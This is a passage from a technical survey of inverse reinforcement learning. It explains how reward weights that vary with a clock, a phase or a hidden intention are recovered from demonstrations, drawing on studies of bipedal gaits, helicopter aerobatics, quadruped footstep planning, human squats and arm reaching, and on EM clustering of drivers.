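A movement can repeat even when its reward doesn't change over the cycle. In *A Robustness Analysis of Inverse Optimal Control of Bipedal Walking*, Rebula, Schaal and colleagues (2019) simulated a walker with a torso and two jointed legs. (Inverse optimal control is much the same problem as IRL, usually with costs in place of rewards.) The walker minimised a weighted sum of squared hip torque, squared knee torque and the rate at which the torques changed, with weights that stayed fixed throughout the step.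 The gait repeated because a separate constraint required the step to end in a configuration that matched its start.

The researchers then tried to recover the weights from a single step, using a search similar to Abbeel and Ng's loop. The search starts with a pool of random but physically possible steps near the demonstration and runs for up to 25 rounds. A logarithm in the objective makes the closest competing steps count most.

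Under ideal conditions, the average error in the weights was below 1 per cent. Noise of 5 per cent in the recording did little harm. The search still identified the most important cost when its model had legs 10 per cent too heavy or walked 10 per cent too fast. It did worst when the researchers added three irrelevant costs, for torso angle, step length and foot height. When the true weights were equal, it gave substantial weight to irrelevant costs but still reproduced the gait closely. Fixed weights can therefore explain a gait, but a close match doesn't prove that they are right.

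Rebula and colleagues also warn that if the model leaves out a constraint, the learner may mistake that constraint for a preference. A learner without the repetition constraint might have to attribute the repetition to the reward.

### Two forms of the clock

When the state doesn't show the stage, the designer can add a clock to it. For a cycle of L steps, the clock is an angle θ = 2πt/L, which returns to its starting point after each cycle. A simple reward that uses it is

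R(s, θ) = (w₀ + w₁ cos θ + w₂ sin θ) · φ(s)

With k features, the learner must now find 3k weights. The clock advances whatever the agent does. The enlarged problem is therefore an ordinary MDP with up to L times as many states, so maximum-margin methods apply to it unchanged.

The alternative is to give each time step its own weights:

Rₜ(s) = wₜ · φ(s)

V(π) = Σₜ γᵗ wₜ · E[φ(sₜ)]

The learner then compares the expert with its rivals step by step. If the weights repeat every L steps, there are kL of them.

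In the four-legged example, suppose the robot earns 1 whenever it lifts the foot that the clock says is due. With γ = 0.9, four behaviours that gave each foot the same long-run time in the air now have different values:

| Behaviour | Long-run time each foot is up | Value with the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Correct order | 25% | 10.00 |
| Reverse order | 25% | 5.26 |
| Correct order at half speed | 25% | 2.60 |
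| Random foot at every step | 25% | 2.50 |

Tying the reward to a clock adds weights to learn. With 10 features and a cycle of 100 steps, the sine and cosine form has 30 weights, while separate weights for each step would total 1,000. At a 5 per cent chance of failure, Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of demonstrations grows by a factor of about 3.6 with 30 weights and 177 with 1,000. The larger factor is pessimistic because each of the 1,000 features can be active at only one step in every hundred, but the sine and cosine form clearly needs fewer demonstrations if the true weights change smoothly.

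*Feature Extraction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arenz, 2014) tries to reduce the number of weights that a time-dependent reward needs. In its motivating example, an expert brings a quantity to 1 at step 25 and to 0 at step 50. A fixed reward might also explain this, but it could be more complicated and depend on features that nobody recorded. If the state has four numbers and the reward is quadratic, each time step needs 14 weights for the state, or 700 over 50 steps. One of Arenz's remedies is to build the reward from a few smooth, bump-shaped functions of time, so that neighbouring steps share weights.

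His other remedy is to match the expert's distribution of states at every time step instead of its feature totals. The resulting reward is

rₜ(s, a) = log qₜ(s) − log pₜ(s) + log q₀,ₜ(a | s) − 1

where qₜ is the expert's distribution at time t, pₜ is the learner's, and q₀,ₜ is a reference policy. The first two terms reward the learner for being in states that the expert occupies more often at that moment. In Arenz's experiments, the method converged faster than existing IRL methods and recovered the goals of a reward that mattered at only a few time steps. If the match becomes perfect, however, the first two terms cancel, and the remaining reward only scores actions by how likely the reference policy is to take them. Such a reward may say little about what to do in a new environment.

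### A hand-written clock for two-legged gaits

Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020), in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*, show how little a clocked reward may need to specify. Their reward is

R(s, θ) = β + Σᵢ cᵢ Iᵢ(θ) qᵢ(s)

Here qᵢ is a measurement, such as the force on the left foot. Iᵢ is 1 during the part of the cycle when that measurement counts and 0 otherwise, cᵢ sets the sign and size of its effect, and β is a constant. The reward penalises force on a foot only while that foot should be swinging, and penalises its speed only while it should be standing.

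Both feet follow the same schedule, shifted in time. A shift of half a cycle gives walking or running, no shift gives hopping, and shifts in between give galloping. Skipping needs four phases per foot instead of two. The other reward terms, for commanded speed, heading, smoothness and torque, stay the same throughout the cycle. Policies trained in simulation on this reward produced these gaits on a real Cassie robot, and a single policy learned to switch between several of them.

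The policy also needs the clock as an input, because otherwise the reward would change in ways its inputs couldn't explain. Siekmann and colleagues supply the clock as one sine wave per foot. The two waves are mirror images in walking and identical in hopping, so a single reading of both can match two different moments in the cycle. Their neural network has a memory, which lets it distinguish a rising wave from a falling one. A policy without memory would need the cosine as well.

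The reward is a weighted sum of measurements whose weights depend on the clock, so in principle an IRL method could fit the weights to demonstrations. Siekmann and colleagues instead chose them by hand. *Learning Bipedal Walking for Humanoids with Current Feedback* (2023) also uses hand-written terms for foot force and foot speed that switch with the phase, alongside fixed terms for forward speed and body height.

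### When the clock is wrong

A clock that runs 2 per cent fast is half a cycle ahead after 25 cycles. In walking, the reward then penalises force on the foot supporting the robot. A stumble can have the same effect immediately, because the clock keeps running while the robot recovers. Softer boundaries between phases can reduce the effect of small timing errors. Siekmann and colleagues treat the start and end of each phase as uncertain and train on the average reward, so the reward weights change gradually. They did this because it made learning more stable and consistent.

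Timing errors also make it harder to learn the weights correctly. Suppose that half the recordings of a walker start with the left foot in the air and half with the right. At every time step, each foot is up in half the recordings. A learner that matches the average at each step can't distinguish these walkers from one that picks a foot at random at every step. The learner has to line up the recordings before it can learn what happens at each stage.

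*Is Optimal Transport Necessary For Inverse Reinforcement Learning?* treats alignment as a choice in reward design and proposes two rewards. One is based on the distance to the nearest expert state at any time, and the other compares the agent with the corresponding segment of the expert's trajectory. The two could differ greatly on a cyclic task. If the state contains positions but not velocities, a robot that freezes in one of the expert's poses gets a perfect nearest-state reward.

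### Helicopters that track a moving target

Aerobatic helicopters provided an early trial of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm on repeating manoeuvres. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, wanted a model helicopter to repeat flips and rolls without a break, and to fly "funnels", which are steeply pitched sideways circles. Their reward penalised deviations from a target trajectory that specified where the helicopter should be at each moment. For one quantity x with target x*(t), the penalty is

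−c(x − x*(t))² = −cx² + 2c·x*(t)·x − c·x*(t)²

The weight c stays fixed, but the weight on x in the middle term changes with time. The reward is therefore time-indexed, and the target determines its whole schedule.

The reward had 24 features, including squared errors, control inputs and changes in those inputs. The researchers recorded a pilot and ran Abbeel and Ng's algorithm to find the weights, but its intermediate weights often produced controllers that were unsafe to fly, perhaps because these weights only have to separate the pilot from the controllers tried so far. The team still aimed to match the pilot but adjusted the weights by hand, raising or lowering those for features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For example, the first flip controller oscillated and the pilot's flips did not, so they increased the penalty on changes in the controls.

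The final controllers flew well. In one funnel, the helicopter completed twelve circuits with a typical position error of 1.5 metres. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits at most. But this is weak evidence that maximum-margin methods can learn cycles, because the target already contained the cycle and people chose the final weights.

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, learned the target itself. They collected about ten demonstrations of each manoeuvre or airshow and typically used the best five. Simple averaging would fail because the pilot flies each one at a different rate, and the average of several possible flights may be physically impossible. Their method instead treats each recording as a noisy, time-warped copy of one intended flight. It alternates between two steps:

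1. Given the current estimate of the intended flight, find the best match between each recorded moment and a moment in that flight.
2. Given those matches, estimate the intended flight again, using a model of how the helicopter moves.

The team could also add advice, such as that a flip should stay in one place.

The gain was clearest in the tic-toc, in which the helicopter swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum with its tail towards the ground. Hand-written targets failed repeatedly, but the helicopter flew the learned target on the first attempt. With a good target, a fairly wide range of reward weights worked. However, the helicopter mainly learned a flight to reproduce, so the target would not change to avoid an obstacle placed in its path.

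### A walking robot whose planner fixed the cycle

Maximum-margin learning has a larger role in *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, in which Kolter, Abbeel and Ng taught a four-legged robot called LittleDog to cross rough ground. Even an expert finds it difficult to demonstrate every footstep, so the teacher gave advice at two levels: a path for the body, and the correct foot position where the robot had stepped badly.

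Both kinds of advice train the same weights. The reward of a body position is the average reward of the footstep states that correspond to it, which makes it linear in w too. The method minimises the size of w plus a price for violations, subject to

w·μ(demonstrated path) ≥ w·μ(other path) + 1 − η

w·φ(correct step) ≥ w·φ(other reachable step) + 1 − ξ

where η and ξ are slacks. The first constraint has a flaw if it applies to every path, because a path can't beat itself by 1. With path advice alone, the exact solution is zero weights, so in those experiments the researchers scaled the margin by a loss, as in MMP.

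The training data consisted of one body path and 20 footsteps on fairly easy terrain, and took about ten minutes to collect. The crossing times were:

| Advice used | Training terrain | Harder test terrain |
|---|---|---|
| Path and footsteps | 31.0 s | 35.3 s |
| Footsteps only | 33.5 s | 45.7 s |
| Path only | Fell | Fell |
| No learning | 40.3 s | Fell |

*A Control Architecture for Quadruped Locomotion Over Rough Terrain* (Kolter, Rodgers and Ng, 2008) describes a planner that always moves the feet in the order back-right, front-right, back-left, front-left. The planner uses geometric rules to keep the robot's centre of gravity over its supporting feet, and lifts each foot in a box-shaped path. The learned weights determine the cost of each possible foothold, not the gait. This cost is based on 22 features: twenty describe the height and slope of the ground at four scales, one flags collisions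 and one is constant.

Kolter and Ng (2010), in *The Stanford LittleDog*, kept this arrangement and added a trot in which diagonal pairs of feet alternate, again in a fixed pattern. *Learning, planning, and control for quadruped locomotion over challenging terrain* (2010) divides the work similarly, learning foothold choices from an expert and using an optimiser for the body's motion. *Optimization and learning for rough terrain legged locomotion* (2011) also plans footholds and body motions, and uses inverse optimal control to reduce the work of designing the costs.

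A fixed reward was enough for LittleDog because the planner already had a foot order. Neither the LittleDog experiments nor the helicopter flights compare a maximum-margin method with and without a clock, so they don't show how much a clock would help when the learner has to find the cycle itself. LittleDog's footstep labels also can't be used to learn when a different foot order would be better, because each label compares places to put a foot, not one foot with another.

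## Tasks with phases: reward weights that switch during the task

A carrier pushes an empty trolley down a corridor and brings it back full of glassware. The corridor is ten cells long and has two lanes, one fast and one smooth. The carrier goes out in the fast lane and returns in the smooth one, covering ten cells of each. Suppose maximum margin planning (MMP) has to learn from this trip with two features, the number of cells covered in each lane. The loss is the number of steps at which a rival trip and the demonstration are in different cells.

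One rival swaps the lanes, going out in the smooth lane and back in the fast one. It also covers ten cells of each, so it scores the same as the demonstration whatever the weights. But it is in a different cell from the demonstration at all 20 steps, so MMP requires the demonstration to beat it by 20. The shortfall is therefore at least 20 for every w.

With zero weights the shortfall is 20, because a trip can differ at 20 steps at most. No other weights give a smaller shortfall, and MMP penalises large weights, so it returns the zero reward.

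No reward weights can make the demonstrated trip score higher than its swapped version, because neither feature distinguishes the two legs of the trip. The margin is not at fault, since a maximum entropy model with the same two features would give both versions equal probability. Unlike the patrol, this task does not have a problem of missing memory. If the state records whether the trolley is full, it distinguishes the two legs, and the carrier follows a stationary policy.

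Separate features for each leg solve the problem. In the order fast out, smooth out, fast back, smooth back, the weights (½, −½, −½, ½) give the demonstration ½ at each step, for a total of 10. A trip that takes the other lane at k steps scores 10 − k. Its loss is k, which brings it back up to 10, so the demonstration beats every rival by exactly the required margin and the shortfall is zero. (If the planner needs positive costs, the designer can subtract 1 from every weight. Every trip covers 20 cells, so this changes no comparison.)

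To write these features, the designer had to know that the trip has two legs and where the first one ends. Several methods are designed to learn this from the recording.

### Weights from a moving window

A simple way to look for a switch is to fit the weights to one short stretch of the recording at a time. *Human Motion Segmentation using Cost Weights Recovered from Inverse Optimal Control* (Lin, Bonnet and colleagues, 2016) did this for people doing squats. The method takes the recorded joint angles, a mechanical model of the body and nine candidate costs, such as torque, power and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). It moves a 0.6-second window along the recording in 0.2-second steps and, in each window, looks for weights under which no small change to the movement would lower its total cost.

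These are the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the solution of a constrained optimisation problem. They are linear in the weights, so the method finds the weights by least squares, without planning any rival movements. Setting every weight to zero would also satisfy the conditions, so the researchers fix one weight at 1, trying each weight in turn. They discard windows in which even the best weights violate the conditions badly, and average the weights from the remaining windows where those windows overlap.

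Eight people each did about ten squats. The weight on power was high while they rested between squats, and the weight on acceleration through space was high while they moved. The researchers report that a threshold on the power weight separated movement from rest with a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on movement and on rest) of 84 per cent. Their figures for individuals range from 81 to 91 per cent and average about 86.

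Accurate boundaries don't require accurate weights, however. For one person, making the test ten times looser raised the share of accepted windows from 54 to 87 per cent. The error between the reconstructed and recorded movements rose from 0.0048 to 0.0078 radians, but segmentation accuracy also rose, from 82 to 84 per cent.

The window length is hard to choose. A long window often includes a switch, and the share of windows that passed the test fell from 79 per cent at 0.6 seconds to 25 per cent at 1.6 seconds. A very short window can pass with the wrong weights, because the constraints on where the movement starts and ends may be enough to satisfy the equations.

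#### A window that grows

Jin, Kulić and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Multiphase Cost Functions*, let the data set the length of the window. They assume that the movement minimises

J = Σⱼ Σₜ ω⁽ʲ⁾·φ(xₜ, uₜ)

where j numbers the phases, t runs over the time steps in phase j, x is the state and u the control, such as the torque at each joint. The learner has one recording, a differentiable model f of how the state changes, and a list φ of candidate features. It has to find the weights ω⁽ʲ⁾ in each phase and the times at which they switch.

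The method uses Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard condition for optimal control. Let pₜ, the costate, be the effect of a small change in the state at time t on the cost still to come. In the usual notation, an optimal movement satisfies

pₜ = (∂f/∂x)ᵀ pₜ₊₁ + (∂φ/∂x)ᵀ ω

0 = (∂f/∂u)ᵀ pₜ₊₁ + (∂φ/∂u)ᵀ ω

The first line passes the effect on later costs back by one step. The second requires that no small change in the control helps. The recording and the model supply all the derivatives, so both lines are linear in the unknowns. Eliminating every costate except the one at the end of the window leaves a single system:

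H · [ω, p_end] = 0

With r features and n numbers in the state, H has r + n columns. Its rank is the number of independent equations. If the rank is r + n − 1, only one solution remains, apart from its scale, and the window is long enough to determine the weights. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Start a short window at time t and lengthen it one step at a time.
2. When the rank reaches r + n − 1, solve for the weights and record them for time t.
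3. If the window reaches its maximum length first, it probably includes a switch, so keep the weights from time t − 1.
4. Move the start to t + 1 and repeat.

A jump in the recorded weights marks a switching point. Noise makes an exact rank test useless, so Jin and colleagues compare the two smallest singular values of H and accept the window when their ratio is large enough.

Lin and colleagues' method has no equivalent of p_end, the costate at the end of the window, and Jin and colleagues attribute its errors to this. For example, a one-second film might show a driver braking because there is a bend ahead. If a method treats that second as the whole journey, it can only attribute the braking to a dislike of speed. Including p_end accounts for the bend.

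Jin and colleagues first tested their method on a simulated arm with two joints, whose cost was a weighted sum of the squared torques. The movement lasted three seconds, and the weights switched after each second:

| Phase | True weights | Average recovered weights |
|---|---|---|
| First second | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.7501, 0.2499 |
| Second second | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.4998, 0.5002 |
| Third second | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.1998, 0.8012 |

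With noisy recordings, the average error in the weights stayed below 0.002, compared with 0.15 to 0.18 for Lin and colleagues' method, and the estimated switch times were off by at most four milliseconds. Three one-millisecond time steps in principle provide enough equations to recover the weights for this arm, but the average window was 145 steps long at the lowest noise level and 555 at the highest, because longer windows average out the noise.

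Six people then did 15 squats each. The method separated squatting from the pause between squats with an average balanced accuracy of about 96 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for Lin and colleagues' method on the same recordings. The recovered weights were the same going down and coming up, with about 98 per cent on joint acceleration, so they give no boundary at the bottom of the squat, where someone looking at the joint angles might put one. Between squats, roughly a third of the weight moved to power.

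Nobody knows the true weights for a human squat, and the recovered weights depend on which candidate features are included. Jin and colleagues used three features and left out acceleration through space, which mattered in the earlier study. Adding more features can lengthen the window the method needs, and the method fails once that window is longer than the phase. On the simulated arm, four irrelevant features increased the average window from 236 steps to 506, in phases of only 1,000 steps. A window that includes a switch can also pass the rank test with weights that belong to neither phase, although this was rare in the experiments.

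Moving windows suit the study of movement, where the aim is to describe what somebody did. For example, Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020) used one in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives* to compare people's strategies in standing jumps to targets at three distances. A robot that has to repeat a task also needs a rule for when to switch weights, but a moving window gives only the weights at each moment of one recording.

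### Segments that end at a place

If a crowd delays the carrier, the change of lane should still happen at the far end of the corridor and not at step 10. Sequential windowed IRL (SWIRL), a method from robotics, handles this by tying each switch to a region of the state space. It assumes that every demonstration succeeds and passes through the same regions in the same order. It has three stages:

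1. **Find the boundaries.** The method sorts short stretches of movement into clusters and marks the moments at which a demonstration passes from one cluster to another. It then groups these moments by state and time, and drops any group that doesn't include a moment from every demonstration. Each remaining group defines a region that ends a segment.
2. **Learn one reward per segment.** The reward for segment i is Rᵢ(s) = −(s − μᵢ)ᵀ Cᵢ (s − μᵢ), where μᵢ is the centre of the region that ends the segment. The matrix Cᵢ sets how much each kind of deviation costs. It comes either from maximum entropy IRL or, more simply, from the inverse of the states' covariance in that segment, which makes deviation expensive in whatever the demonstrator kept steady.
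3. **Learn a policy.** A reinforcement learner practises the task with a counter added to its state. The counter records how many regions it has reached, and so which reward applies.

The counter multiplies the number of states only by the number of segments. The covariance version also doesn't need a record of the demonstrator's actions or a model of the environment, so it could learn from video.

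The most relevant test of SWIRL was a parallel-parking simulation in which the car could not observe its own speed. Without the speed, the car's state doesn't show whether it is reversing or pulling forward, so no stationary policy can park. After 250,000 time steps, SWIRL with a learned model of the car parked successfully 95 per cent of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time, and maximum entropy IRL with one reward and a cloned policy both had a success rate of zero. However, SWIRL differed from the other methods in having both separate rewards and a counter. A single reward with access to the same counter might also have done well.

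Experiments with a surgical robot help to separate the parts. The robot had to reach for a sheet of gauze, grasp it, lift it and pull it flat, and SWIRL found these four segments in 15 demonstrations. The score adds up the unevenness of the gauze over the task, so values closer to zero are better:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | −8,210 |
| One cloned policy | −7,591 |
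| One cloned policy per segment | −3,516 |
| SWIRL | −3,110 |

Dividing the task into segments accounts for about 90% of the improvement over a single cloned policy, and the rewards and further practice account for the rest. Without the cloned policies as a starting point, SWIRL completed only the first two steps.

The learned rewards seem to matter more when the task changes. The robot next learned to cut gauze from five demonstrations of following straight lines, which SWIRL divided into two segments, reaching the start of the line and cutting along it. On straight lines, SWIRL and a cloned policy trained only on the cutting segment had similar errors, 0.21 and 0.23 centimetres from the line. On curves with a radius of 3 centimetres, SWIRL's error was 0.57 centimetres and the cloned policy's was 3.03. SWIRL's error grew to 2.44 centimetres on the tightest curves.

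SWIRL fails if a new obstacle blocks one of the regions, since the counter then never advances. It also can't use demonstrations with the steps in different orders, and its developers expect it to struggle with states as large as camera images.

### Subgoals

Michini and How (2012), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each phase a simple reward, which is a positive constant at one state, called a subgoal, and zero everywhere else. Given recorded state-action pairs and the transition probabilities, the learner sorts the pairs into groups and finds a subgoal for each group. Within a group, they assume that the probability of an action increases exponentially with its value, as in Bayesian IRL.

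The number of groups is not fixed in advance. A prior called the Chinese restaurant process assigns the pairs to groups one by one. Pair i joins a group that already has c pairs with probability c/(i − 1 + η), and starts a new group with probability η/(i − 1 + η). Large groups therefore tend to grow, and a small η keeps the number of groups low. The algorithm alternates between resampling each pair's group and each group's subgoal. To save time, it considers only states that the demonstrator visited.

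Michini and How tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with walls, where a move goes in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time. In one task, the demonstrator visited three places and returned to the start. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, MMP and Bayesian IRL all failed to settle on a reward that reproduced the demonstrated actions. The subgoal method succeeded and found all four true subgoals. In another task, which had a single fixed reward, all the methods ended with about the same number of errors.

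Together, the two tasks are good evidence that the older methods failed because of the loop rather than some general weakness. But the researchers generated the loop from subgoals, just as their model assumes, and they acknowledge that a single reward with time-dependent features could have explained it. They also counted errors only on the recorded actions, so the result measures fit rather than prediction.

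The method's main gap is that it ignores the order of events, as Bayesian IRL does. Michini and How suggest that a robot can visit the subgoals as waypoints in the order the demonstrator reached them, but this order comes from the recording and is not part of the learned reward. A single rewarded state also barely specifies the route to it. In the carrier's corridor, a reward at the far end makes two equally long lanes equally good, so the method would need extra subgoals along the way to represent the preference for one of them.

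The algorithm solves the planning problem only once for each distinct state in the demonstrations. In the grid tests, this took 15.3 seconds at the start, and each round then took 0.21 seconds, compared with 1.16 to 3.27 seconds for the other methods. Michini and How consider this an advantage when the environment is large and the demonstrations are short. The advantage shrinks with long demonstrations, and Arora and Doshi warn that the likelihood takes a lot of computation when state spaces are large and trajectories are long.

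Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, extended the approach to continuous states and tested it on real vehicles. In one experiment, a person carried a switched-off quadrotor through a manoeuvre by hand. The algorithm reduced the recording to four subgoals, which the quadrotor then used as waypoints in flight. In another, the algorithm found six subgoals in 30 seconds of driving by a remote-controlled car.

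### Whether enough phases will fit anything

One objection to all these methods is that a learner with enough phases can explain any behaviour. In the extreme case, every time step is its own phase, and the reward merely lists what the demonstrator did.

The carrier's corridor shows how quickly this happens. If the carrier can change lanes at every step, there are 2²⁰ possible trips, or about a million. Count a trip as explained if some weights make it beat every rival by the required margin. This happens exactly when the trip stays in one lane throughout each phase, which gives the following totals:

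| Phases available | Trips that some weights explain |
|---|---|
| One | 2 |
| Two, with the boundary at the turn | 4 |
| Two, with the boundary anywhere | 40 |
| Up to five, with boundaries anywhere | 10,072 |
| Twenty | 1,048,576 |

The objection is right about 20 phases, where a perfect fit means nothing. With five phases, a perfect fit is informative because the learner still cannot explain 99 per cent of trips. Letting the learner place the boundary makes a perfect fit less informative, since it raises the number of trips the learner can explain from 4 to 40.

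Each method limits the number of phases in some way. SWIRL drops boundaries that don't appear in every demonstration. Michini and How's prior favours few groups, but how strongly depends on η. For 75 recorded actions, the expected number of groups is about 5 if η is 1 and about 22 if η is 10. Jin and colleagues accept weights only when a window contains enough equations to determine them and the weights nearly satisfy those equations. An arbitrary movement would usually fail this test. However, they lowered the threshold for the ratio of singular values from 100 on the simulated arm to 6 on the human squats, because the chosen features only approximately explained how people move.

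These safeguards make overfitting less likely, but only new data can show whether it has happened. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) uses held-out recordings to test a model in which hidden intentions drive the switches. For phases defined by time, the best available tests come from people reaching with one arm.

### Constant and switching weights in arm movements

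The recordings come from *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* (Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues, 2011). Seated people pointed at a vertical bar from five starting postures, using only the shoulder and elbow. Berret and colleagues explained the movements with constant weights. For their most typical participant, energy made up 58 per cent of the total cost and joint acceleration 28 per cent.

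Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether weights that change during the reach would do better. They divided each movement into equal stretches of time and gave each stretch its own weights on seven candidate costs. Their algorithm repeatedly computes the best movement for the current weights and then adjusts the weights to reduce

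log(1 + e⁻ᵐ)

where m is the amount by which the person's movement beats the computed one. This is a smooth relative of the hinge loss in MMP, so the study is closer to maximum-margin learning than its probabilistic description suggests.

For each posture, the researchers fitted the weights to ten trials by one person. They then predicted that person's other ten trials and 20 trials by a second person. The average errors in the joint angles were:

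| Weights | Training trials | New trials, same person | New person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10.4° | 10.9° | 11.5° |
| Six stretches | 6.4° | 7.7° | 7.9° |
| Eight stretches | 5.6° | 7.0° | 8.2° |

Six stretches reduced the error by 38 per cent in training, 29 per cent on new trials and 31 per cent on the new person, so most of the improvement was not overfitting. Using eight stretches instead of six improved the predictions for the same person but made those for the new person slightly worse, so overfitting may begin there. The benefit depended heavily on the starting posture. In the fifth posture, eight stretches cut the error on new trials from 18.1° to 9.3°. In the fourth, the error with constant weights was already only 3.0°, and eight stretches reduced it to 2.8°.

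This is the fairest comparison of constant and switching weights among these studies, because the same algorithm fitted both. Its main weakness is that it involved only two people.

Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used 15 people and tested whether one set of time-varying weights could serve for everyone. They gave every two recorded time steps their own weights, so a movement of 50 steps would have 175 weights in place of 7. These are the average errors over the five postures:

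| Weights | Sets of weights | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Time-varying, for each person and posture | 75 | 9.7° |
| Time-varying, for each person | 15 | 12.5° |
| Time-varying, for everyone | 1 | 12.5° |
| Constant, from Berret and colleagues | – | 15.7° |

The shared weights reduce the error by about 20 per cent compared with the constant ones. Mehrdad and colleagues report 27.65 per cent, but they base this on an overall error of 11.17°, which doesn't match their results for the five postures. The value 11.17° also appears as the error for the fifth posture in the comparison with 75 sets, so it is probably a copying mistake.

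Even the 20 per cent may not be entirely due to switching, because the constant weights came from a different algorithm and the new one also used the recorded joint velocities. Running the new algorithm with constant weights would have shown how much was due to switching, as it did in the 2025 study. The shared weights were also based on one trial from every person in every posture, so the 2026 study didn't test them on new people.

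The two accounts disagree about what people minimise. The time-varying weights fall mostly on joint acceleration, especially at the start and end of the reach, with some weight on changes in torque in the middle and little on energy. Mehrdad and colleagues argue that when prediction errors are as large as those of the constant weights, many combinations of costs fit about equally badly, so the constant weights' emphasis on energy may be unreliable. Their own shared weights are still 12.5° out on average, so they may be unreliable for the same reason. Weights that vary with time can also make up for a missing feature. For example, a person might care about accuracy at the target throughout the reach, and a model without that feature could represent it as a growing penalty on acceleration near the end.

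One set of weights for everyone did about as well as a separate set for each person, with average errors of 12.53° and 12.51°. Using one set for all five starting postures, instead of a separate set for each, raised the error from 9.7° to 12.5°. In this task, the weights seem to vary less between people than between starting postures for the same person.

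## Rewards that depend on context or hidden intention

The researchers who studied arm movements knew who was reaching and from which posture, so they could fit separate weights to each person or posture. Recordings often lack these labels. A navigation company may have a car's trips without knowing which family member drove or whether the driver was late. The reward then depends on information missing from the data, such as who is acting, what they want at the moment, or what situation they think they are in.

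This problem is simpler when the hidden reward differs between recordings but stays the same within each one, and harder when it can also change partway through a recording.

### One reward per recording

Suppose a family shares a car, and each recording covers one week of five trips to town. Over five weeks, the car takes the river road on 5, 4, 3, 1 and 0 trips, and the hill road on the rest. A single maximum-entropy reward fitted to all 25 trips gives the river road an advantage d of ln(13/12), or 0.08, which implies a driver with almost no preference. The weekly counts look more like two drivers with opposite preferences.

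Expectation-maximisation (EM) can find such groups without labels. It is a general way to fit a model when part of the data is missing, in this case the label that says which reward lies behind each recording. Vroman (2014), in *Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describes the method for IRL, which she and three co-authors first published in 2011. The user chooses the number of groups, K. Each group j has reward weights θⱼ and a share ρⱼ of the recordings, and the algorithm alternates between two steps:

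1. **E-step.** Compute the probability zᵢⱼ that recording i belongs to group j, which is proportional to ρⱼ · Π π(a | s; θⱼ), where the product runs over the recorded actions.
2. **M-step.** Set each ρⱼ to the average of zᵢⱼ over the recordings. Then run IRL once per group, giving recording i the weight zᵢⱼ.

For the family car, suppose the starting guess is that driver A takes the river road 80 per cent of the time, driver B takes it 20 per cent, and each drove half the weeks. The E-step then assigns the five weeks to A with probabilities 0.999, 0.985, 0.8, 0.015 and 0.001. The M-step moves A's river share to 81 per cent (d = 1.45) and B's to 15 per cent (d = −1.73). The next E-step raises the third week's probability from 0.8 to 0.91. The result depends on the starting guess, and if that guess gives both drivers the same river share, the algorithm never separates them.

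To act on behalf of a new demonstrator, Vroman computes the probability of each group from one recording and plans with the probability-weighted average of the groups' rewards. This maximises expected value only if the rewards share a scale. In this kind of model, larger reward weights also mean more consistent choices. If A and B are equally likely, the average d is −0.14 and the car takes the hill road, only because B chose more consistently.

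Vroman first tested the method on a small grid with puddles, using 12 recordings from one expert who avoided the puddles and another who ignored them. When she asked for five groups, the method returned two distinct policies and three copies. The second test used a driving simulator like Abbeel and Ng's. A person drove three times in each of four styles, which combined avoiding or hitting other cars with avoiding or ignoring the edge of the road. EM can use any IRL method in its M-step, so Vroman compared several. The score is the value lost on a new recording by a driver who avoided cars but didn't mind leaving the road:

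| Method | Value lost |
|---|---|
| EM with Syed and Schapire's multiplicative weights | 1.78 |
| EM with Abbeel and Ng's projection method | 1.50 |
| One reward for all recordings | 1.45 |
| EM with Syed and colleagues' linear program | 1.37 |
| EM with maximum causal entropy | 0.44 |
| EM with maximum likelihood | 0.32 |

Maximum likelihood here means choosing the weights that make the recorded actions most probable, as in Bayesian IRL without the prior.

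Clustering that used Abbeel and Ng's method did no better than a single reward. A likely reason is that the E-step requires the probability of each recording under each group's reward, which a margin method doesn't estimate. The test used only 12 recordings and the final score covered only one driving style, but the gap between the two probabilistic methods and the rest is large.

#### Choosing the number of rewards

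Nonparametric methods let the data influence the number of groups. In *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2018) use the Chinese restaurant process, as Michini and How did, but group whole recordings instead of single actions.

Each new group adds a lot of computation because it requires solving a separate IRL problem. Rajasekaran and colleagues therefore take only one gradient step on each reward before they reassign the recordings. They also resample the assignments, which removes groups with very little probability. They prove that the procedure still converges, though only to a local optimum. The user no longer chooses the number of groups, K, but still sets the parameter that controls how readily new groups form.

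### Rewards that switch within a recording

Clustering whole recordings fails if the driver changes their mind partway through. Russell, and later Ng and Russell, had asked whether a learner could find "locally consistent" rewards for different regions of the state space when behaviour is far from optimal under any one reward. Nguyen, Low and Jaillet took up that question in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (2015) and let the reward switch at any step.

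In their model, each time step has three parts. The agent first keeps its previous reward or switches to another, with probabilities that depend on the current state. It then chooses an action that suits the current reward, with some randomness. Finally, the environment moves to the next state. The probability of a whole recording, including its hidden rewards r₀, r₁ and so on, is therefore

P(s₁) P(r₀) · Πₜ τ(rₜ | rₜ₋₁, sₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ; rₜ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

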